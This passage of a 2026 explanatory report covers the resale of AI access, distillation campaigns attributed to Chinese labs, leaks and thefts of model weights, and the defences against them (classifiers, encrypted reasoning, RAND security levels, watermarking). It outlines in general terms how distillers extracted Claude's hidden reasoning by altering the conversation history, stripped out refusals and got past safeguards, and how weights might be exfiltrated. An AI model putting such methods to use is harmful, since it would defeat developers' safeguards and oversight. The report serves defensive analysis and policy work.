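Reselling the $5 credit loses money even without an identity check, so the sellers who do it in bulk must create accounts for less than 50 cents each. An identity check ends the resale of promotional credits and makes it unprofitable to resell access bought with a stolen card, but it barely affects the resale of subscriptions. A fast ban is more effective against subscription sellers. At $5,000 of use a month, the seller needs about 12 days to recover the $202 cost. If the developer detects the sharing and bans the account after ten days, the seller loses about $35, unless the bank reverses the original payment.

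The developer could also remove the subsidy. If a $200 subscription allowed only $200 of use at official prices, nobody could resell it at a discount. According to gogoduck912, one developer did this, and that kind of resale collapsed within a week. The change hurts honest subscribers who use the model heavily, and it hurts the developer, which uses generous plans to attract them. Reducing free credits also hurts honest users, since students and new companies lose the chance to try the model properly.

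A spending cap on new accounts is probably the best compromise. If an account can use only $15 in its first week, and the developer can usually identify a reseller by then, the reseller earns $1.50 on an account that cost $2. Most newcomers would never reach the cap, although a startup launching a product might. Willison wants customers to be able to set a strict spending limit on their own keys, so that a thief could run up a bill of, say, $50 instead of $25,000.

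Sellers can respond by raising their prices. At 30% of the official price, the account with the promotional credit earns $30, which nearly covers the cost of its identity check. Customers who only wanted a bargain might leave, and those who can use the official service would probably return to it. A developer in Shanghai can't use the official service and might well pay the full official price or more. Economic controls can therefore make resale small and expensive, but some of it will continue as long as the regional block remains.

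These controls also do nothing about model substitution. A seller who answers with a free Chinese model needs no Anthropic account, so Anthropic has nothing to check or ban. On $20 of supposed Claude use, the seller still collects $2 and pays perhaps 20 cents to run the substitute. Each control that makes real access more expensive widens that margin, which makes selling a fake more tempting.

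## Copying a model through its answers: the distillation campaigns

Some people use reseller proxies to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government accused several Chinese AI companies of copying American models this way.

### How a model learns from another's answers

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In the original form of distillation, a developer trains a *student* model to reproduce the probabilities of a *teacher*. This needs access to the teacher's internals, which Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) calls the white-box form. Commercial APIs normally return only text, so a company that wants to copy a competitor's model works roughly like this:

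1. It collects prompts in the areas where it wants to improve, such as fixing bugs in code.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the teacher's reasoning if it can get it.
3. It throws out the bad answers, often with another model as the judge.
4. It trains its own model to predict the saved answers token by token. At each step, training reduces −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the token that the teacher actually wrote.

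Suppose the teacher gives one word a 70% chance and another 30%. A developer with white-box access sees both probabilities at once, while an API customer sees one word per answer and has to ask many times to estimate them. With enough answers, step 4 still pushes the student towards the same probabilities, so the main disadvantage of copying from text is that it takes more data.

The teacher can also grade the student's answers, write practice tasks or clean up existing data. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published on Interconnects, the researcher Nathan Lambert describes most distillation as this fairly benign kind of data processing.

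Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model without any training. A distiller never obtains the original weights, needs its own model and computers, and ends up with a partial copy that is best in the areas it asked about. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out that distillation still gets around all the protections companies pay for to guard their weights. However, a distiller has to send a great many requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can detect them and slow them down, which it can't do when someone runs stolen weights on other computers.

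### Permission makes the difference

Developers routinely distil models. Google trained Gemma 3 partly on the outputs of a larger model, and DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller ones based on Qwen and Llama. Frontier companies also distil their own models to sell cheaper versions.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Both use the same technique, so they differ mainly in whether the contract allows it. API terms have long forbidden customers from using outputs to build competing models. According to Interconnects, American academics worried about this clause for years, but nobody took action against the smaller model builders.

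The campaigns of 2026 involved fraud as well as breach of contract. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes false identities, stolen cards and stolen API keys. An academic who trains a small model on a few thousand Claude answers may break the same clause without defrauding anyone.

### Anthropic's February account

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI complained to a House committee about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, and Google disclosed the next day that it had disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

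Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* followed on 23 February 2026 and reported much larger numbers: over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It blamed three companies.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after | How Anthropic attributed the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
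| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product roadmap |

These are good kinds of evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the records behind them. It says in some cases industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms.

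Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The prompts evidently worked on any model, so a developer should expect distillers to target a new model on launch day, when its new protections have had the least testing.

The campaigns sent sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account, which is not suspicious. A programmer with a coding agent could get through that many in a few days, and a limit low enough to catch the distillers would annoy many honest customers. The prompts also looked ordinary. In one that Anthropic gives as typical, Claude is told to act as a careful data analyst. The campaign became visible only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.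 One proxy network made even that pattern harder to see by mixing this traffic with unrelated customers' requests across more than 20,000 accounts.

### The campaigns after February

By September Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It gave totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
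| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The growth since February is hard to measure because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at finding campaigns. But Alibaba's total alone is nine times the combined total in the February account.

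Traffic per account varied widely. On its busiest day, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each. Xiaomi's accounts averaged about 13 requests a day, and one Moonshot network's averaged fewer than 6. A limit of 100 requests per account per day would therefore have hindered Alibaba but not the other two. Even Alibaba could have kept up its peak under that limit by using 30,000 accounts. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that, according to Anthropic, the proxy networks control hundreds of thousands.

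The remaining two companies relied on middlemen. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to run a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that the service was meant to harvest conversations. This gives some support to the rumour among Chinese developers that resellers make most of their money from the logs.

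Moonshot also secretly forwarded requests from customers of its own Kimi models to Claude, showed them Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. DeepSeek did the same to some people who used its models through coding tools. The customers' data, apparently including live credentials for a Russian government database, went to an American company without their knowledge. The forwarding also makes safety tests less reliable, because anyone who evaluated Kimi through Moonshot's service at the time may have received Claude's answers to some of the questions.

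### The US advisory and China's reply

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. According to MeriTalk, the agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists the models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. According to CyberScoop, the agencies inferred from the scale that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that they also accepted that distillation is a legitimate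 research technique.

Five of the six names in the advisory match Anthropic's list. The agencies added StepFun and left out Xiaomi and SenseTime. The overlap is limited confirmation because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, and the advisory may partly repeat them.

In April, the Chinese embassy had already called the accusation "pure slander" in response to a White House memo on the same subject, according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. Zhipu did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's claims in October.

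### How much distillation explains

Anthropic wrote in February that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on American models. Lambert, who has helped build the open model Olmo 3 and uses a lot of synthetic data, disagreed in Interconnects the same week and called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. For the other two companies, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. That is substantial next to the 20 billion in one of Olmo 3's training sets, and could meaningfully improve a model. Lambert still didn't consider it crucial, partly because using another model's answers well is a difficult research problem, and training on them sometimes makes the student model worse.

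Alibaba's later campaign involved 151 million exchanges, which would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens on the same assumption about exchange length. That assumption may be too generous for coding agents, which split one task into many short exchanges, but even a tenth of that total would match everything Lambert was considering in February.

Collecting more copied answers doesn't necessarily improve a model in proportion. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argued in August that copied answers matter mostly at an early stage, when a developer trains a model on examples of good work. Those sets have typically had around a million prompts. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Because it has to learn from its own attempts, a developer can't get this stage from a competitor. As reinforcement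 learning has grown, the share of a model's performance that comes from copied examples has shrunk. Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a company enters a field where it is far behind, such as advanced physics problems.

CNAS notes, however, that once one Chinese developer has copied an ability, others can distil it from that developer's model, so the number of requests to Claude understates the effect of distillation.

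The White House has argued that distilled models do not match the originals. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, added in April that their abilities may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that distilled models no longer consistently fall short, citing the hacking abilities of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. If a distilled model can surpass the original in some areas, something other than copying must be contributing.

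Distillation probably saves these companies months in particular areas, but it probably isn't the main reason they can build good models. The evidence is thin on both sides. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for chip export controls, and Lambert's figures are an outsider's rough estimates. In a commentary for Lawfare, Sokhansanj reasonably asked policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they lock in new restrictions.

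### Whether the safeguards survive

The safety objection to distillation is that the copy gains the original model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic wrote in February that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and in September that the safeguards "do not transfer". That conclusion depends on several assumptions.

Training one model on another's answers clearly transfers ability, or AI companies would not distil their own models. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can also help a model reach dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. This is plausible, because better general reasoning helps with most tasks, but Anthropic gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether the effect is large.

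The distiller also has to leave out the refusals, which is easy. A company that asks Claude to fix code will rarely see a refusal, and it can delete the few that turn up. Distillers already choose which behaviour they copy. DeepSeek had Claude write bland alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from such topics. A company that wanted to copy Claude's caution about viruses could collect its refusals in the same way.

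Distillation doesn't copy the classifiers, but it is harder to tell whether the student model learns any of the caution that Anthropic trained into the original model's weights.

A 2023 experiment suggests that distillation can even make the student model less cautious than it was before. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues performed a small-scale distillation by retraining Meta's Llama 2-Chat on Alpaca, a set of mostly harmless instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. The share of harmful requests that Llama 2-Chat complied with rose from 0.3% to about 16%. The OpenAI model had some safety training, but training on its ordinary answers did not transfer that caution to the student.

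In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model some trait, such as a fondness for owls or a tendency to give harmful answers, and had it write lists of numbers with no visible connection to the trait. A student model trained on the numbers picked up the trait, but only if both models had started from the same base model. The Chinese companies train their own base models, so their models probably don't pick up Claude's caution this way from its coding answers. The experiment tested preferences and bad behaviour, though, and caution might work differently.

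Tests of the finished models are consistent with this but are weaker evidence. In 2025, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. In 2026, CAISI rated Zhipu's GLM-5.3 the open-weight model with the strongest hacking abilities so far, and Anthropic found its safeguards easy to bypass, as CNN Chile reports. Anthropic says Zhipu had distilled those abilities from American models. Still, a company that spends little on safety will produce a weakly protected model whether it copies or not. To separate the two causes, someone would have to train the same student model twice, with and without the teacher's refusals, and compare both with a version that had copied nothing.

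A distilled copy lacks the original model's safeguards, as Anthropic says, but the company that trains it can add its own. So far the accused companies have put little effort into doing so.

### What the developers do about it

#### Finding the group behind the accounts

Anthropic looks for signs that many accounts belong together, such as shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing. It tries to connect the group to one organisation before acting, because banning accounts one by one achieves little. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, the company quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic may now require identity verification for accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those that fail.

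None of this catches the transcripts that SenseTime bought, because the requests came from people with genuine questions and the copying happened afterwards on a middleman's server.

#### Classifiers

Anthropic also runs classifiers that look for attempts to extract training data. It strengthened them when it launched Fable 5 and now uses a two-stage version for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic compares this version's robustness to that of the safeguards against bioweapons and reports a false positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

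Classifiers are better suited to catching distillation than serious hacking, because distillation is much more common. Suppose a provider handles a billion requests a day, and 3 million of them, Alibaba's peak, come from distillers. The other numbers here are invented. If the classifier catches 90% of the distillers' requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it flags 2.7 million requests correctly and about 1 million by mistake. Nearly three in four flags are correct, whereas for a filter aimed at rare attacks it might be one in 500.

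*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes how Fable, at launch, passed requests flagged as suspected distillation to Opus 4.8. That fallback suits hacking and biology requests better than distillation, because most of these companies were copying Opus models. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, found that the safeguards spoiled its results, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests in areas where the filter makes few mistakes, which at least makes trial and error expensive.

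#### Protecting the reasoning

Claude works through a problem in writing before it answers, and these transcripts are the most valuable training data because the student model can imitate every step instead of seeing only the result. Lambert agrees that answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on.

Anthropic therefore shows customers at most a summary of Claude's reasoning. It returns the full reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends this back with the next message so that Claude can continue. Distillers tried to extract the hidden reasoning. One company sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. A common method was to change the earlier part of the conversation so that Claude would reveal the reasoning it had written.

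Preserved thinking checks that the conversation before an encrypted block is the one that produced it, and the API returns an error if anything has changed. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the check first applied to accounts created from 31 August 2026, where the abuse was concentrated. With Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to every API account. On several recent models, only the account that created a block, or one linked to it, can use it, so a banned distiller can't carry its collected blocks over to new accounts.

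These measures also burden honest developers. Many programs shorten a long conversation midway to save money, or change the available tools, and those programs now need rewriting. A developer can have the affected blocks removed instead, but Claude then answers without its earlier reasoning and may use many more tokens. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for customers and outside researchers to check how the model reached an answer, which hurts safety work.

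#### The 90% to 99% figure

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports "early evidence" that the new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. The figure counts only the reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, which on some days were too few to measure. It leaves out ordinary answers, which distillers can still collect, and transcripts that they buy elsewhere. It also covers only extraction that Anthropic recognises, so if distillers evaded detection, the reduction would look larger than it was.

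The drop is probably real, since distillers had been extracting reasoning in bulk and Anthropic closed the routes it knew about, but it may be less decisive than it sounds. A 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave 15 million, and a 99% cut would leave 1.5 million. Lambert puts a typical training set at about 1 million prompts. The comparison is crude because the percentages refer to tokens rather than exchanges, but a patient distiller might still gather enough for one good set.

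CNN Chile reports that Anthropic had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to evade the new defences, but expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other for a long time. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company also turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that AI companies have had "mixed success" against misuse generally, and must weigh prevention against easy access to their products. Distillers will go to a competitor that is less willing to lose sales, which can undo part of Anthropic's work.

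### Tracing a copy after training

A ban cannot recover the data once a company has finished training on it, and the original developer may want proof that the new model learned from its own. The crudest clue is that some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude. Lambert attributes this to training on Claude's text, from which a model learns which words often occur together. This is weak evidence of a deliberate campaign, because Claude's conversations are also common on the web, and a careful company would delete the name before training.

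A watermark would be better evidence. In one common method, a secret key sorts the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before the model chooses each word, and the model slightly favours the green ones. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green words. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues trained models on watermarked answers and looked for traces of the watermark in the resulting models. They could detect it with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

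Even such a faint trace can be detected in a large enough sample. Suppose half of all words are green by chance, and a suspect model writes 52% green words. In a sample of 10,000 words, an innocent model would write about 5,000 green ones, with a standard deviation of 50. The suspect wrote 5,200, which is four standard deviations more, and an innocent model would write at least that many only about three times in 100,000.

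The test works best when the investigators can run the suspect model and know roughly what text it trained on. Both conditions are realistic when the model's weights are public and the developer has kept its logs, so Anthropic could in principle have tested the published Qwen models this way. But the defences that Anthropic listed in February and September don't include a watermark. Distillers could also weaken the mark by having another model reword the answers before training. Code was a large part of what these companies wanted, and it is harder to watermark than prose because a program often allows only one correct next word.

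Even a clear result would come only after the model had been copied. It could support a lawsuit or a government sanction, but the copy would keep working. By then, other developers could have trained on the copy's answers, and the mark would get fainter with each round of copying.

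## Leaked and stolen weights

Unlike distillers, people who hold a model's weights do not need the developer's servers. In the two best-known leaks, the weights came from people who had permission to have them.

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta granted access case by case. About a week later, somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people downloading a file also send pieces of it to others. Meta asked some websites to remove copies, but there was no central server to shut down. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops.

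LLaMA had no classifiers and no training to refuse harmful requests, so Meta's only real control was choosing who received the file. That control failed when one recipient passed the file on. Meta does not seem to have named the leaker publicly. If it sent everyone identical files, nothing in the leaked copy would have shown who leaked it.

In late January 2024, an anonymous account uploaded a model to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Users noticed that it did unusually well on tests and that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French AI company. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model. He said the copy was watermarked and had been compressed by storing it at lower precision. The watermark may have helped Mistral recognise the customer's copy, but Mensch did not explain how the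 company identified the source. Mistral didn't fight the leak, and Mensch suggested only that the uploader might credit the company.

The American research institute RAND wrote in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that there was at least one known case, "and arguably two", of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. The arguable case is probably the Mistral leak, since the company had already given the leaked model to several customers and was working on newer ones.

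### Why nobody can undo a leak

As with published weights, the developer can't monitor, update or switch off a leaked copy, and the holder can cheaply remove its refusals. Retraining can also weaken the safeguards by accident, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which standard tests often failed to show the damage. Licence terms help little. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used one.

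Stealing a model is also far cheaper than training one. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In 2024, RAND estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief needs suitable computers and the model's architecture, and may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

Today's largest models are harder to run at home than LLaMA was. Just holding the weights of a two-terabyte model takes at least ten accelerators (specialised AI chips) with 200 gigabytes of memory each. That rules out most hobbyists, but it hardly slows down a criminal group with stolen cloud accounts, let alone a government.

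Some people also work to preserve copies of models. *LibreAGI* (2026), an article on a Korean developers' forum, describes a members-only BitTorrent site for storing open models. Members earn four times the normal credit for sharing a model when only one copy is left. On 30 November the site's public catalogue listed 33 models, 23 of which had been modified to remove refusals. The original developers had published these weights deliberately, and all the listed versions were still available on Hugging Face, but a network like this would preserve a stolen model just as well.

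### Thefts and attempted thefts since then

Most cases made public since the Mistral leak concern know-how, which is not stored in one large file as weights are. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen.

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account while secretly working with two Chinese companies, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026). The Indian Express article *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports that the documents covered Google's AI chips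 and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, but neither article mentions weights.

Elon Musk's xAI accused a former engineer of revealing its training techniques for Grok 4 in a recruiting presentation at OpenAI. A judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in June 2026. According to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026), the judge reasoned in part that merely receiving a secret does not count as acquiring it under federal law. A company that downloaded a stolen model would have more trouble using that defence, because downloading is an active step.

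Some incidents sound like thefts of model weights but exposed no weights. In March 2026, Anthropic published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error, but the code contained no model (OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026)). The headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez's April article said that users had "leaked" Mythos Preview, but they had only used the hosted model through a contractor's access.

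Around the start of November, an anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, claimed in *numbat* to be uploading an unfinished Anthropic model. The evidence offered is weak, so it is best to treat the claim as a rumour. The name *numbat* matches a codename from the Claude Code leak, which anyone could have read. The user also points out that the file sizes and number formats are consistent with one another, but a careful forger could arrange that too. The page listed only one of the model's 772 parts, and nobody could run that part on its own.

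#### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, a team that searches OpenAI's offices for surveillance equipment found a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Someone had plugged it into a USB port about two days earlier. The room had no camera, but footage from elsewhere in the building showed a product engineer near the room almost a dozen times in September. OpenAI then installed a camera there, which filmed the engineer checking behind the television, according to the FBI's complaint as reported in The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026).

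OpenAI reduced the engineer's access to its systems and offices in stages to avoid disrupting the investigation (Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026)). The FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October. The charge, secretly intercepting conversations, carries up to five years in prison. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese outlet Ifeng.

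OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data. That is plausible, since a microphone can't copy weights, and an engineer with easy access to them would have had less reason to bug a meeting room. But this was the company's own account, given while the investigation was continuing. OpenAI also believed that the engineer planned to plant more devices. Recorded conversations about who holds the weights and how the company guards them could help someone steal them later.

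### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report gives companies and governments a common scale for how well a developer protects its weights. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. They then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker that a system should withstand. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

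| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of the controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Two-step login, logs of who opened what |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Several people approve sensitive access, a restricted interface to the weights |
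| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret information |

RAND's security levels SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how much priority the attacker gives an operation. SL4 covers operations that leading states can run more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers the handful they prioritize most. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of these operations.

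The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would hold against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The scale is therefore good for comparing companies, but it is weaker evidence that a company at SL4 would keep out a foreign intelligence service. The scale may also become outdated quickly. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers with fewer resources, so controls that stopped an ordinary criminal group in 2024 may not stop the same group now.

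#### Where the developers stand

Developers don't publish a RAND security level for their whole company, so readers have to infer it from their other statements. When Anthropic introduced stricter security in May 2025, it aimed to stop sophisticated attackers other than states. It left sophisticated insiders out of scope, although RAND includes insiders in SL3. In its 2026 system card, Anthropic accepts that a determined and highly capable state might well succeed in stealing the weights. Its stated goal is therefore roughly SL3, except for protection against sophisticated insiders.

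Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's scale directly, recommending SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks and SL4 for models that could automate AI research. SL2 seems low for a dangerous model, since RAND warns that it does not cover insiders, one of the biggest risks at that level.

Outside assessments are less flattering but also less direct. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to promise to develop protections instead of specifying them in advance, which makes it hard to check whether they have kept their promises. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though the speaker expected this to fade. The practice fails to meet even SL2, which allows weights only on servers.

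RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024, and others share that view. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote a first draft of what it would require, with help from security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. They plan for an attacker with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

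Their network has no outside connections, so it could protect a model that a company uses for its own research but not one that answers the public. RAND likewise thought that off-the-shelf tools could not feasibly defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Claude Fable and ChatGPT need the internet to reach their customers, so the models that the public uses will probably stay below SL5 for some time.

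### How developers guard the weights

A developer that wants to make a two-terabyte model hard to steal has four main controls, which work best together.

**Fewer people and machines.** The developer finds every copy of the weights, including old test versions and backups, deletes those it doesn't need, and moves the rest to a few dedicated servers. Most researchers don't need the file itself, so they get an interface that lets them run experiments but not copy the weights. Some experts RAND interviewed would cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical. A good interface makes that number less important, because many people can then work with the model without being able to take it.

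**Two-person approval.** No employee can export the weights or change the code that handles them without a second employee's approval. One employee makes the request, a second checks the reason, and the system carries out the request only after both have confirmed with their own security keys. If one employee in 100 would help a thief, both employees would be willing in only about one in 10,000 randomly chosen pairs. The real protection is weaker because a thief can choose an accomplice, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it. Thiergart and colleagues also require two people to be present in the most sensitive rooms.

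**Encryption during use.** Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted numbers inside a protected part of the chip. In outline, it works like this:

1. The chip's maker builds a secret key into the chip, which gives it an identity that others can check.
2. When the chip starts, it produces a signed statement of the code it is running.
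3. A separate server compares this with a list of approved code, and sends the key to the weights only if they match.
4. The chip decrypts the weights internally, runs the model, and encrypts whatever leaves.

An attacker who controls the rest of the computer then gets only scrambled data. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) reported that a group of more than 20 experts ranked this protection fourth in importance among AI security priorities. A tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. Neither was in the top six for cost-effectiveness, which fits with the years it takes to design new chips.

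Current chips also have security gaps. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and that commercial designs aren't built to resist physical attacks. An attacker might also extract the weights by combining several approved operations, which current chips have no way to prevent.

A model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, so a developer can cap how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights. At 100 kilobytes a second, a two-terabyte weight file takes about 231 days to leave. A thief who first compresses the file to half its size still needs about 116 days. The cap also covers legitimate traffic, so if that uses 90% of the allowance, the thief has only 10 kilobytes a second and the full file takes more than six years.

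The cap works less well for a popular service. At about four bytes per token, 100 kilobytes a second supports roughly 500 conversations at 50 tokens a second each. A service with 500,000 simultaneous conversations needs 100 megabytes a second, which would let a thief copy the whole file in under six hours. The developer can split the load across 100 separate sites, each capped at one megabyte a second, so that a thief inside one site would need 23 days. That leaves a reasonable amount of time to catch the theft if someone is watching the traffic, but a thief inside all 100 sites could take a different piece from each and still finish in under six hours.

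RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits, and some thought them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The limits would not have stopped Ding. If the 2,000 pages came to 20 megabytes, they would have passed through the cap in just over three minutes. The argument for a cap seems strong for weights, though, because a cap still works after a thief has got past the passwords and approvals, as long as the thief can't change the cap too. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want the limit built into the physical connection. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant data centres.

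### Copies at cloud partners and in government clouds

A developer that sells its models through other companies' clouds needs copies of the weights there. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" among the ways to steal a model, and warns that one such copy can defeat otherwise excellent security. If a developer has SL3 protection in its own data centre but its cloud partner has only SL2, the weights effectively have SL2 protection against a thief who can choose where to attack.

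The risk of a leak depends heavily on the contract. If the partner runs the hardware but the developer keeps the decryption keys, confidential computing can stop the partner's staff from reading the weights. If a customer runs the model on its own computers, as Mistral's early customers apparently could, the developer relies on the honesty of the customer's staff, much as Meta relied on its researchers.

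In 2024, Microsoft set up GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies in a cloud with no internet connection. This isolation protects well against outside theft, and staff with security clearances have passed checks that a private company can't easily carry out. But the developer can't use its usual monitoring on a disconnected copy, and each update has to be installed separately. The developer may not learn how the agency uses the model, or that someone has copied it, unless the agency discloses it.

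### Marking each copy

A developer that has to share its weights with partners can mark each copy so that a leak can be traced. Before sending the weights to a partner, it picks a secret set of numbers in the file and raises or lowers each one slightly, in a pattern unique to that partner. The changes are too small to noticeably affect the model's answers. If a copy appears online, the developer subtracts the original weights from it and compares the differences with each partner's pattern.

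The method can work even after someone has altered the file. Suppose the mark covers 10,000 numbers, and fine-tuning or compression then adds random changes ten times as large as each nudge. No single number reveals the mark, but adding up the matches with the right partner's pattern gives a total of 10,000 nudges, while the random changes have a standard deviation of only 10 × √10,000 = 1,000. The match is ten standard deviations above chance, and other partners' patterns give totals near zero. Averaging two partners' copies would halve both marks, but each would still be five standard deviations above chance, which would identify both sources.

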